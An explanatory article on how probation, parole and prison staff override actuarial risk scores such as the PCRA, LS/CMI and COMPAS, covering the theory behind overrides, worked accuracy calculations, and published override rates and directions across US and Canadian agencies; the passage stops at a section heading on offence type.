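# Professional overrides of actuarial risk instruments in probation and corrections

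## How a risk score becomes a supervision level, and where staff can override it

A professional override is a decision by probation, parole or prison staff to replace the risk level a statistical instrument has produced for a person with a different one. Probation is a sentence served in the community. Parole is supervision after prison, as is supervised release, which has replaced parole for federal crimes in the United States. In each case, an officer meets the person, checks that they keep to the conditions and arranges treatment. The risk level normally determines how much of each the person gets.

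Actuarial instruments add up fixed, scored items, such as past arrests, age, work and drug use, to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which covers the company's commercial tool, compares the method to setting a driver's car insurance premium from the accident records of similar drivers. American agencies began using such instruments as early as 1923, according to *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The estimate applies to a group of people with the same score. For example, about 40% of the people who scored 4 on an older federal scale of 0 to 9 could be expected to reoffend, but nobody could tell from the score which ones would. The usual argument for letting staff override the score is that an officer may know something about a person that no item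 covers.

Risk scores are mainly used to set supervision. They can also affect treatment referrals, early release, parole and pre-sentence reports (Arbour, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*). Prisons use actuarial tools to set security classifications and levels of treatment, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Youth Risk/Need Assessment*.

### One person through the PCRA

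US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). For example, an officer might assess Dale, a hypothetical 44-year-old who has served a prison term for selling drugs and is starting supervised release. The officer reads his file, interviews him and scores 15 items. Six concern his criminal history: number of arrests, any violence, variety of offences, earlier violations under supervision, conduct in prison, and current age. Three cover education and work, two drugs and alcohol, three family and friends, and one his attitude to supervision and change. Dale also fills in an 80-question form about his thinking styles, but his answers do not count towards his risk level.

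Suppose he gets three points for his record, one because he has no job and one under family and friends. His total is 5 out of 18, the top of the low band. The table gives the four bands, with figures from *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), which analysed 58,524 assessments. The figures are for people whose level no officer had changed. Contacts include meetings with the person, and calls and visits to employers, relatives and treatment providers.

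| PCRA score | Level | Average contacts a month | Arrested within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| 6–9 | Low/moderate | 1.7 | 10.9% |
| 10–12 | Moderate | 2.5 | 21.0% |
| 13–18 | High | 3.3 | 32.0% |

Policy determines what each supervision level entails, and it can change while the statistics stay the same. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts temporarily let more people onto its low-risk standards, which mean less monitoring and fewer restrictions. The scoring has also changed. A second version of the PCRA added ten scored items on violence that sort people into three further categories, and in mid-2017 the federal system began taking these categories into account when setting supervision levels. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses data only up to that point.

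Dale's officer can seek an override after his score has produced a level and before that level determines his supervision. If she thinks "low" understates his risk, she can propose a higher level. Had he scored higher, she could have proposed a lower level if she thought the original overstated his risk. An override doesn't change how the items were scored, so Dale's 5 points and original level of low stay on the record. The adjusted level is recorded alongside them and determines how she supervises him.

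Federal policy recognises two kinds of override, both of which need a supervisor's approval. Dale's officer can use a policy override if he falls into one of four categories named in the rules: people with sex offence convictions, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. If he had been convicted of a sex offence, the rules would have recommended starting him at the highest level whatever his score, and moving him down later if a fuller assessment showed that he did not belong there. A discretionary override covers any other reason. For example, if Dale told his officer that he meant to find the man who testified against him, which no PCRA item records, she could move him up to moderate with a full written justification.

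Policy and discretionary overrides are less distinct in practice than in the rules. Cohen and colleagues used text-mining software to analyse the written reasons for 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, and found that 45% were based on a policy ground such as a sex offence or serious mental illness. The researchers reclassified these as policy overrides, so their split between the two types differs from the one in the agency's own reports.

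### What a higher level means for the person

The adjusted level affects how people are supervised. In the same federal data, people whom officers moved from low to high averaged 3.1 contacts a month, compared with 3.3 for people who scored high and 1.1 for people left at low. Among people who scored low, 55% of those with an override received treatment under a probation office contract, compared with 10% of those without one. Sex offence cases account for much of that gap, since four in five of them were in treatment, and some would presumably have been in treatment at any level. Among people with discretionary overrides, the figure was 23%, about double the rate for those without an override.

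Other agencies increase contact more sharply from one level to the next. *Supervision 101* (2022), a guide from CSOSA, the agency that supervises people in Washington, DC, prescribes one face-to-face meeting every 90 days at the minimum level, two a month at medium and four a month at maximum. Moving someone from minimum to maximum therefore raises the number of meetings from about four a year to 48. At the maximum level, half of the meetings take place in the community rather than the office.

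Closer supervision can bring more breaches to light even if the person behaves no worse, because it adds meetings the person can miss and visits where an officer can notice a failed drug test, a lost job or a forbidden companion. A federal court can extend or revoke supervised release, as Doyle (2021) explains in *Supervised Release (Parole)*. The government need only show that a breach is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial, according to Hocter in *Federal Supervised Release and Domestic Violence*. Revocation is not automatic, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Supervised Release Amendment* (2025) stresses that courts should assess each case individually when they respond to alleged non-compliance.

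Breaking the rules of supervision can also raise a person's supervision level. The State of Minnesota's *Minnesota Adult Probation Standard of Supervision Policy (JRI Framework)* (2026), a draft not yet in force, defines supervision level as "related to but distinct from risk". It would let agencies raise someone's level for repeated technical violations, which are breaches of those rules that are not themselves crimes. A person whose level goes up may then face more checks, and violations found in those checks may keep the level high. The draft also warns staff against over-supervision and would let them lower a level after 90 days of compliance and progress.

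### The LS tools and COMPAS

Minnesota's draft relies on an instrument from the Level of Service (LS) family, which originated in Canada. The older LSI-R has 54 items in ten domains. The LS/CMI, which combines risk assessment with case planning, has 43 items, each scored 0 or 1. Ontario has its own version, the LSI-OR, and the YLS/CMI is for young people. LS/CMI scores fall into five bands: very low (0–4), low (5–10), medium (11–19), high (20–29) and very high (30–43).

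Bands this wide lose information. Arbour and colleagues used machine learning to predict reconviction from every answer on the form in 45,535 assessments from Québec's provincial prisons. Compared with those predictions, the five bands misclassified some people, especially older people. The published level can therefore be wrong about a person in ways that the assessor's own answers would have revealed. The researchers propose using the data better rather than giving staff more discretion.

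On the LS/CMI form, the override comes right after the total for Section 1, which contains the 43 scored items. Later sections record specific risk factors, prison experience, other problems in the person's life, and characteristics that affect their response to treatment. This information doesn't count toward the score, but an assessor may use it to justify an override, as the tool's publisher, MHS, explains in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*.

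COMPAS, the Northpointe tool, scores the risk of violent reoffending as a weighted sum of components. It then converts the sum into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group that the agency chooses. Deciles 1 to 4 typically count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Age carries much of the weight, so the results can be surprising. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a man of 51 with several past arrests for violence who lands in decile 3. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would land in decile 8. The guide advises staff to look closely at such cases and consider an override. It says staff can be expected to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, while the LS/CMI manual says overrides should be used in fewer than 10%.

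New York State included the possibility of an override in the software's recommendations. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed 16,303 people on probation outside New York City for two years. One of the four recommended supervision levels was medium "with a possible override to high". Of the people in that group, 47% were rearrested, compared with 32% at plain medium and 57% at high. The instrument itself had classed this group as riskier, so the suggested override didn't rest on an officer's hunch about one person.

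### The fourth principle

The override in the LS tools comes from the theory behind them. *Classification for Effective Rehabilitation* (Andrews, Bonta and Hoge, 1990) set out four principles for matching people to services. The risk principle is to reserve intensive services for higher-risk people and give lower-risk people little or nothing. The need principle is to treat problems that drive offending, such as drug misuse, rather than those that don't, such as low self-esteem. The responsivity principle is to fit the style of treatment to the person's abilities and way of learning. The principles became the risk-need-responsivity (RNR) model, which now underlies much of correctional practice.

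The fourth principle, professional override, has no letter in the acronym and is often left out of accounts of the model. Even Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007), a well-known summary by two of the model's originators, focuses on the other three. *The Risk-Need-Responsivity model* (Bonta, 2023) includes the override, renamed professional discretion, as number 12 of 15 principles. As Bonta describes it, a professional may depart from the first three principles when a person's circumstances fall outside them, but only for specified reasons and not on "unstructured clinical judgement".

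On this account, the professional may depart from the model's recommendation without changing the estimate of the person's risk. Dale's officer could accept that he is unlikely to reoffend and still want to see him every week for a while, because he is newly released and has no settled place to live. If her agency sets how often officers meet people by supervision level, the simplest way to get the extra meetings is to classify him as moderate risk. MHS similarly distinguishes predicting risk from managing it, and suggests that some overrides happen because assessors treat the two as one task. An adjusted level may therefore reflect a second opinion about risk or a decision about workload and services, and the level alone does not show which.

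### Structured professional judgment

Some risk tools have no override because the assessor's judgment, rather than a total score, determines the risk level. This approach is called structured professional judgment. With the SAVRY, a tool for young people, the assessor rates a list of factors that research has linked to reoffending, then "weighs all the information" and decides whether the young person is at low, moderate or high risk, according to the Louisiana Office of Juvenile Justice's *Community Supervision Classification System* (2022).

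When staff override an actuarial instrument, the same person has two risk ratings, one from the score and one from staff. Researchers can later check which rating was more accurate by seeing who reoffends. The larger body of research comparing human judgment with statistical prediction is related, but it mostly covers people who judge without seeing a score.

### Recidivism, predictive validity and the AUC

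Researchers making that check measure reoffending, or recidivism, in different ways. Cohen and colleagues counted any arrest for a new offence within 12 months, excluding technical violations. The 2020 federal study used a 24-month period. The Québec researchers counted new sentences, and Jimenez, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and Application of the LS/CMI in Nebraska Probation*, counted any return to probation or jail after discharge. Partly because of these differences, published rates for people on probation range from 22% to 65%. Comparing two ratings within one study is safer than comparing rates across several.

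Predictive validity is how well scores or levels separate the people who go on to reoffend from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the first had the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(R > N) + ½ P(R = N)

where R is the rating of the person who reoffended and N that of the person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Take five invented people:

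| Person | Original level | Reoffended? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moderate | Yes |
| B | Low/moderate | Yes |
| C | Low/moderate | No |
| D | Low/moderate | No |
| E | Low | No |

Two people reoffended and three did not, so there are six pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not. A outranks C, D and E, for three points. B ties with C and D, for half a point each, and outranks E, for one more. The total is 5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.83. Real instruments have lower AUCs. The PCRA's ranged from 0.709 to 0.783 when its developers first tested it, and Lansing found 0.71 for COMPAS in New York.

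Suppose an officer overrides E from low to high. E, who did not reoffend, would then rank above both people who did, and the AUC would fall to 3 out of 6, or 0.5. If the officer had instead raised B to moderate, every pair would be in the right order and the AUC would be 1. An override can therefore improve or worsen prediction, depending on whom the officer picks. The AUC depends only on how people are ranked, not on how high their levels are. If all five moved up one level, it would stay at 0.83, even though all five would be reporting to their officers more often.

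## When departing from a score should help, in theory

### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of a justified override comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgment with formulas. In the example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table gives him a 90% chance of going this Friday. But he has a broken leg this week, and anyone who knows that should cut the estimate to almost zero. Corrections researchers have adopted the term "broken leg", as in the title of Guay and Parent (2018), *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, which analyzes changes to LS/CMI risk levels.

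The broken leg justifies departing from the table for three reasons. It is rare, so nobody has enough past Fridays with broken legs to calculate a rate. It is decisive, so nobody has to weigh it against Glotz's love of films. And the table has no entry for it, so using it doesn't count the same fact twice.

Few facts in a probation file are this clear. One would be a stroke that left Dale, the hypothetical man on supervised release, unable to leave his bed. No PCRA item records this, and his chance of arrest would drop to nearly zero. His threat to find the man who testified against him is also rare and missing from the items, but it is much less decisive because people often don't carry out their threats. Facts that make a new offence almost impossible are easier to think of than facts that make one almost certain, so the analogy supports lowering a risk level better than raising one. It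 doesn't support raising Dale's level for his past arrests, because his score already includes them.

Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice things a formula misses. But he thought that "this one is different" was a prediction and should be checked like any other. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the way to check is to collect all the cases in which the clinician felt this way and count how often the clinician was right. If the formula did better in those cases, the clinician should stick to it.

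Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might do better by departing from the formula less often. They suggested, as one explanation, that clinicians rarely get clear feedback on their predictions. An officer who moves a man from low to high risk may never find out that she was wrong. If the police arrest him, she seems to have been right, and if they don't, she can credit the extra supervision.

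Two later experiments suggest that feedback helps people predict reoffending. In Dressel and Farid (2018), members of the public read short descriptions of defendants and were told after each of 50 predictions whether they were right. They predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) reports that when Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study without feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people.

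### The case for discretion

An old defence of discretion is that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person either will or won't, for reasons in their own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to a similar argument in medicine that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is useless too. An officer who says "I've seen this before" is also relying on past cases, usually fewer than the formula uses.

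A better defence of overrides is that officers have information the formula lacks. Recht argues that formulas beat experts almost by definition when both have the same information and researchers judge them by their average success. Among people whose recorded facts are identical, the best single prediction depends only on how often such people reoffend, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate that. But this argument assumes that the expert has no extra information, and the officer who has just visited Dale in hospital has some. A statistician could reply that the formula should include strokes, but there may never be enough cases to give rare facts a weight.

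Recht also points out that formulas go out of date as populations change, that missing data can make them unreliable, and that professionals who always defer to them may lose their expertise. These are good reasons to keep officers involved and to update the tools, but they aren't evidence that officers can tell which scores are wrong.

Another argument is that staff may stop using a tool they can't override. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change its forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.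 People who could make either kind of change also made smaller errors, because more of them relied on the model.

The amount of control made little difference. In a second, online experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust it at all. If officers respond similarly, an agency could win their cooperation by giving them a narrow power to override. But the participants were volunteers who could reject the model outright. Probation staff usually have to complete the assessment, although an officer who distrusts it can still pay little attention to the result.

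Limiting the number of overrides might also make people choose more carefully when to use them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a series of decisions. She should use one only if the gain now exceeds the value of keeping it for later. Suppose she has one override and two cases left, and half of all cases offer no gain while the rest offer 10 points on average. Saving the override is worth 5 points on average, so she should use it on the first case only if it would gain more than 5 points.

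In this model, if most overrides help a little and a few help enormously, she should wait for the exceptional cases. She can use her overrides early and routinely if the gains are all similar. Broken legs are exceptional cases, so on Meehl's view she should wait.

Real caseworkers also respond to what is available. Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers in St. Louis homelessness services shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had recently come free. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing.

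### Judgment against statistics

Researchers have compared expert judgment with statistics in parole since the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men in Illinois one point for each favourable factor out of 21, such as having held a job, and compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. Recht gives the results:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
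|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man.

Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons of expert judgment with statistical or other mechanical methods, drawn from medicine, psychology and other fields. By Recht's account, the mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Advocates of risk tools relied on results like these for decades.

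The evidence on crime was weaker than commonly believed. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews in 2021 and found that none had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgments. Two-thirds of the 46 underlying studies of judgment dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used decisions, such as whether to release someone, in place of actual predictions. But a board may release someone it considers risky because the law requires it.

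A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025), fills much of this gap by including only studies that tested both methods directly. It covers 31 studies, with 169 effect sizes drawn from 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The result held across populations, settings and measures of reoffending, and when the researchers allowed for the risk of bias in the studies.

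This is strong evidence against replacing the tools with unaided judgment, but it doesn't show whether overrides help. An officer making an override has already seen the score, and she leaves most scores alone, changing only those she thinks are wrong. Officers could be much worse than the tool across a whole caseload and still improve on it in a few well-chosen cases.

Seeing the score probably makes people more accurate. In the maths-test experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely gave forecasts that differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see them. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, Green and Chen (2019) found that people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but considerably worse than the algorithm alone. On average, their departures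 from the advice therefore reduced accuracy.

People may be poor at telling when they know better than an algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less so. However, judgment doesn't always reduce accuracy. Guy (2008) surveyed 113 studies of structured professional judgment, the approach behind the SAVRY. The assessors' ratings predicted about as well as actuarial tools, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Those assessors use judgment to rate everyone, though, while an officer using overrides chooses particular people.

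### The break-even rate

How risky do people need to be before moving them up a level makes prediction better? Suppose that each level stands for a probability, namely the share of people at that level who reoffend. One way to measure accuracy is squared error. Count reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0, take the difference between that and the assigned probability, and square it. Lower is better. If a group's true rate of reoffending is *q* and its level assigns everyone in it the probability *p*, then:

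average squared error = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same whichever level the group is in, so only the distance between *p* and *q* matters. Moving the group from a level with rate *a* to one with a higher rate *b* therefore reduces the error only if the true rate is nearer to *b*, which means that it lies past the midpoint:

*q* > (*a* + *b*) / 2

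Take invented rates of 7% for low and 40% for high. The break-even rate is 23.5%.

| True rate of the group | Error if left at low | Error if moved to high | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.134 | 0.190 | Worse |
| 23.5% | 0.207 | 0.207 | None |
| 30% | 0.263 | 0.220 | Better |

The officers were right that "low" understated the risk of the 15% group, since these people reoffend at more than twice the low rate. But moving them to "high" makes the predictions worse, because it overstates their risk by more than "low" understated it. If there were a "medium" level with a rate of 18%, the break-even rate for moving from "low" to "medium" would be 12.5%, so moving the 15% group there would improve the predictions.

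By the same arithmetic, overrides can reduce accuracy when officers see too many broken legs. Suppose officers move 100 people from low to high, but only 30 are genuine exceptions with a 40% risk, and the other 70 are ordinary low-risk people with a 7% risk. The group reoffends at a rate of 16.9%, well below the break-even rate, so the overrides reduce accuracy overall. With these rates, more than half of the 100 would need to be genuine exceptions before the overrides helped.

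At the federal arrest rates of 4.0% for low and 32.0% for high, moving a group from low to high should help only if the group's true arrest rate is above 18%, the midpoint between the two. For a move of one step, to low/moderate, the threshold is about 7.5%. A downward override should help only if the group's true rate is below the midpoint between the two categories' rates.

The condition applies to squared error, not to the AUC. Suppose everyone starts at low risk and officers move only the 15% group to high. The AUC improves because a riskier group now ranks above a safer one, even though the squared error gets worse. Closer supervision may also change how many people reoffend or get caught, so the rate researchers observe after an override may differ from the rate the group would have had without the override.

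### Likelihood and severity

An agency may also raise someone's supervision level because the possible harm is more serious, without thinking that the person is more likely to reoffend. Imagine two men who each have a 7% chance of reoffending. If they did, one would probably shoplift and the other would probably commit a serious assault. If the agency considers the assault 20 times as harmful, the second man's expected harm is 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, compared with 0.07 for the first man and 0.4 for a shoplifter with a 40% chance of reoffending. The agency could reasonably see the second man more often than either shoplifter, provided that the extra meetings help prevent an assault.

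If the agency does this by recording the second man as high risk, its records imply a 40% chance that he will reoffend. A researcher who later compares the risk levels with arrests will probably count the override as a mistake, although nobody at the agency thought he was more likely to reoffend. The federal policy overrides for sex offences and persistent violence may partly reflect this kind of concern.

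Taking severity into account doesn't have to depend on an officer's discretion either. Recht's argument for formulas works with any measure of how bad an outcome is, so an agency could decide in advance how much worse it considers one offence than another and write that into its rules. It could also record the estimated risk and the supervision level separately, so that a man with a 7% risk could have weekly meetings and still be recorded as low risk.

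## How often staff override and in which direction

Staff accept most of the scores their instruments produce. In the case records researchers have examined, staff usually override the scores of no more than about one adult in six, and most of those overrides are upward. But rates vary widely between agencies, and staff in Quebec and Georgia lowered risk levels often enough that an override cannot be assumed to be upward.

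The table covers seven groups. The federal figures come from a 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues, who also summarise Guay and Parent's study of 3,646 adults in Quebec and McCafferty's 2015 study of young people in Ohio. The Ontario figures come from *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021), which used a large archive of assessments. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) counted overrides at the start of sentences in Quebec, and *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) studied young people in an urban region of the province. The parole figures come from *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023).

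| People assessed | Tool | Sample | Override rate | Share of overrides that were upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision, 2012–2017 | PCRA | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |
| Ontario | LSI-OR | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
| Quebec adults at the start of a sentence, 2008–2011 | LS/CMI | 15,744 | 4.1% | 76% |
| Quebec adults on probation or released from custody | LS/CMI | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |
| Georgia parole, scores next to a threshold, 2013–2015 | State risk score | 8,352 | 26.3% | 43% or 57% |
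| Young people in urban Quebec | YLS/CMI | 597 | 32.5% | 93% |
| Young people in Ohio | Ohio Youth Assessment System | 11,008 | 7% | – |

The Ohio rate combines overrides in both directions. Georgia has two possible figures because the paper's own numbers conflict, as explained below.

### US federal probation

The federal study covers people in all 94 federal judicial districts who had their first PCRA assessment between August 2012 and July 2017. Their average age was about 40, 18% were women, and drug offences were the most common conviction, at 44%. Most scored low (32%) or low/moderate (38%), while 22% scored moderate and 9% high.

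Officers overrode 27,480 of these levels. They filed 12,321 under the sex offence policy, 1,931 under the other three policy categories and 13,228 as discretionary. The discretionary share is larger than in the 2016 federal study, whose researchers reclassified many discretionary overrides as policy overrides. Only about 250 overrides lowered a level, almost all of them discretionary.

People who scored low could move up by one, two or three levels. How far they went depended heavily on the type of override:

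| Type of override | People who scored low | Moved to low/moderate | Moved to moderate | Moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 5,596 | 3.5% | 6.8% | 89.7% |
| Other policy | 319 | 43.0% | 27.9% | 29.2% |
| Discretionary | 6,851 | 74.6% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| All | 12,766 | 42.7% | 10.1% | 47.3% |

Nearly half of the low scorers with overrides went straight to the top level, about five in six of them because of the sex offence policy. Officers using their own discretion usually moved people up one level, but they sent more than 900 low scorers directly to high.

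These moves had a large effect on the high-risk group because few people had scored high. Overrides raised the share of the sample classified as high risk from 8.5% to about 15%, and roughly 44% of the people officers supervised at that level had scored lower. In the smaller sample that Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2016, the high-risk share doubled from 5.7% to 11.4%. An agency that looked only at its override rate of about 10% could miss how much of its most intensive supervision was going to people with lower scores.

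The federal count covers only first assessments, so it may overstate how long people stay at the higher levels. The sex offence policy started people at the highest level pending a fuller review, and the count does not include any later move down.

### Ontario and young people

Ontario's override rate was 15.4%, about one and a half times the federal rate. Fewer than 400 of the roughly 6,200 overrides were downward. Another Canadian study, by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), had similar results. Cohen and colleagues report that staff in that study raised the risk levels of 14.9% of people and lowered those of 1.6%. Sex offences don't explain the high rate in that study, because staff also overrode the risk levels of 15.1% of people convicted of other crimes.

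Staff in Ontario may once have used overrides less often. Frechette and Lussier describe a study from when the LSI-OR was new that found only 19 overrides, or 2.7% of the sample. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that override rates for the same instrument can vary widely.

Override rates for young people vary even more. In urban Quebec, Parent and colleagues found that staff raised the risk levels of 30.3% of young people and lowered about 2%. Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir (2016) studied 388 young people in Canada, just over half of whom had committed sexual offences, and found that staff raised the risk levels of about 59% and lowered none. In Ohio, by contrast, McCafferty found an override rate of 7%.

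### Where many overrides went down

In Guay and Parent's Quebec sample, staff lowered 144 levels and raised 93. Frechette and Lussier studied adults in the same province, assessed with the same tool, and found the opposite: 153 lowered and 497 raised. The two studies look less contradictory as shares of everyone assessed:

| Quebec study | Levels raised | Levels lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Guay and Parent | 2.6% | 3.9% |
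| Frechette and Lussier | 3.2% | 1.0% |

Staff raised levels about equally often in both samples, but lowered them nearly four times as often in Guay and Parent's.

People in custody made up 38% of Frechette and Lussier's sample, but this doesn't explain the gap, because staff lowered only about 1.3% of levels even among people serving their sentences in the community. Timing may matter more. Frechette and Lussier used only assessments from the start of a sentence, when staff may know little about the person and have no record of how they behave under supervision. If Guay and Parent's sample included later assessments, staff might have had more grounds for lowering a level, but this is a guess.

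In Quebec, most overrides were downward in one study and upward in a larger one. Even in the larger study, almost a quarter were downward, compared with about 1% in the federal system.

Georgia's parole agency scores people from 1 to 10. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision, the most intensive level, for 9 or 10. Officers can choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell studied 8,352 people released on parole between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a threshold (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers departed from the recommendation for 2,195 of them.

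The paper's summary figures list 1,254 upward overrides and 941 downward ones, but its breakdown by recommended level adds up to the reverse. The breakdown is probably right, because it better matches the averages for the whole sample, such as years spent in prison and number of violent arrests. Downward overrides made up 57% of the total according to the breakdown and 43% according to the summary figures. Even the lower share is far higher than in Ontario or the federal system.

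The breakdown by level also shows what officers did when they could move people either way:

| Recommended level | People | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,142 | 17.3% | Not possible |
| High | 4,492 | 12.7% | 21.0% |
| Specialised | 1,718 | Not possible | 18.1% |

At the middle level, officers moved 943 people down and 570 up. Some of this difference could come from the mix of scores at that level, which includes people who scored 6, one point above standard, and people who scored 8, one point below specialised. If more people scored 6 than 8, a move down would have been a small step for more people than a move up.

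Georgia's overall override rate of 26.3% doesn't apply to the whole parole population. Everyone in the sample scored within one point of a different recommendation, so officers may have found it easier to justify changing the level.

### Why rates and directions differ

Agency rules account for part of the variation. The sex offence policy produced 45% of the federal overrides. Excluding those leaves a rate of 5.8%, close to the rates in Quebec, although without the policy officers would probably have made some of them at their own discretion. Frechette and Lussier found no sign that Quebec had a similar policy requiring overrides for particular groups.

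Rules can also affect how far levels move. The LS/CMI user guide lets staff raise a level by any number of steps but lower it by only one. Staff in Frechette and Lussier's sample largely followed this rule. Of the 153 people whose levels they lowered, 152 moved down one step, while 62 of the 497 people whose levels they raised moved up two. Frechette and Lussier suggest that the rule may also affect how often staff choose each direction. A guide that restricts only downward moves could lead staff to think that the tool underestimates risk more often than it overestimates it.

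The direction of overrides also depends on people's initial risk level, since staff can only move someone up from the lowest level (a floor effect) and down from the highest (a ceiling effect). An agency with many low scorers will therefore tend to have more upward overrides, even if its officers are equally willing to move people either way. In Frechette and Lussier's sample, people who scored 10 or lower out of 43 made up less than a fifth of the sample but received about half of the overrides, nearly all of them upward.

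Floor effects explain little of the federal pattern, though. In the 2020 study, officers could have lowered the levels of the roughly 177,000 people who scored above low, but did so for about 1 in 700. They raised about 1 in 9 of the roughly 237,500 who scored below high. Of the roughly 22,000 who scored high and could only be moved down, officers lowered 33. If officers had been equally willing to move people in either direction, they would have made thousands of downward overrides.

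How close a score is to a threshold also matters. In Quebec, people whose levels staff lowered were on average 3.4 points from the band below on the 43-point scale, compared with 4.9 for people without an override. People whose levels staff raised were 3.2 points from the band above, compared with 6.1 for those whose levels staff lowered. Some overrides may therefore be small disagreements with the score that are enough to change the person's band. An officer who thinks a score should be two points lower has no reason to request an override if both scores fall in the same band.

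Officers may also face more blame for rating someone's risk too low than for rating it too high. Suppose an officer leaves a man at low risk, sees him once every three months, and he then commits a serious assault. Anyone who reviews his file will see that she could have raised his level and didn't. If she moves a harmless man to high risk and sees him every week for two years, he loses time and may lose a job, but with no crime to investigate, probably nobody will ask her to explain. Raising the level is therefore safer for her, even when she thinks an assault is unlikely. Frechette and Lussier make a related point about dread, the tendency to give too much weight to rare but frightening events, such as a new sexual offence, and too little to the much more common outcome in which nothing happens.

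Blame could account for much of the imbalance in the federal system, but none of these studies measured it. Parole officers in Georgia presumably face it too, and they still lowered many people's levels. Workload may have the opposite effect, because an officer with too many cases has a reason to look for people who need less supervision and lower their levels, provided that her supervisors will accept it.

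That acceptance is part of local culture, meaning what colleagues and managers in an office treat as normal. McCafferty found that override rates varied between Ohio counties, although all used the same state tool. But counties can also differ in the people they supervise and the services they can offer, so this variation doesn't prove that their cultures differ. In Quebec, the adult rate stayed between 3.6% and 4.8% over about three years and was highest in 2008, when the province introduced the LS/CMI. Staff may have overridden the tool more while they were getting used to it.

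### COMPAS and the LSI-R

Published override rates for COMPAS and the LSI-R in probation or parole are hard to find, even though agencies have used both tools widely. The COMPAS guide's figure of about 10% is an expected rate, not a count of actual overrides. The "possible override to high" in Lansing's New York study is a suggestion by the software, which an officer may or may not have followed.

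The rates for the LS/CMI and LSI-OR are a poor substitute for the missing LSI-R figures. The tools are closely related, but staff overrode between 2.7% and 15.4% of risk levels on the LSI-OR alone, depending on the study. An agency would have to count the changes in its own records, by direction and starting risk level, to learn how often its officers override the LSI-R or COMPAS.

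## Which groups are overridden

Override rates differ most by type of offence, and those differences explain much of the variation by race and between men and women.

### Offence type

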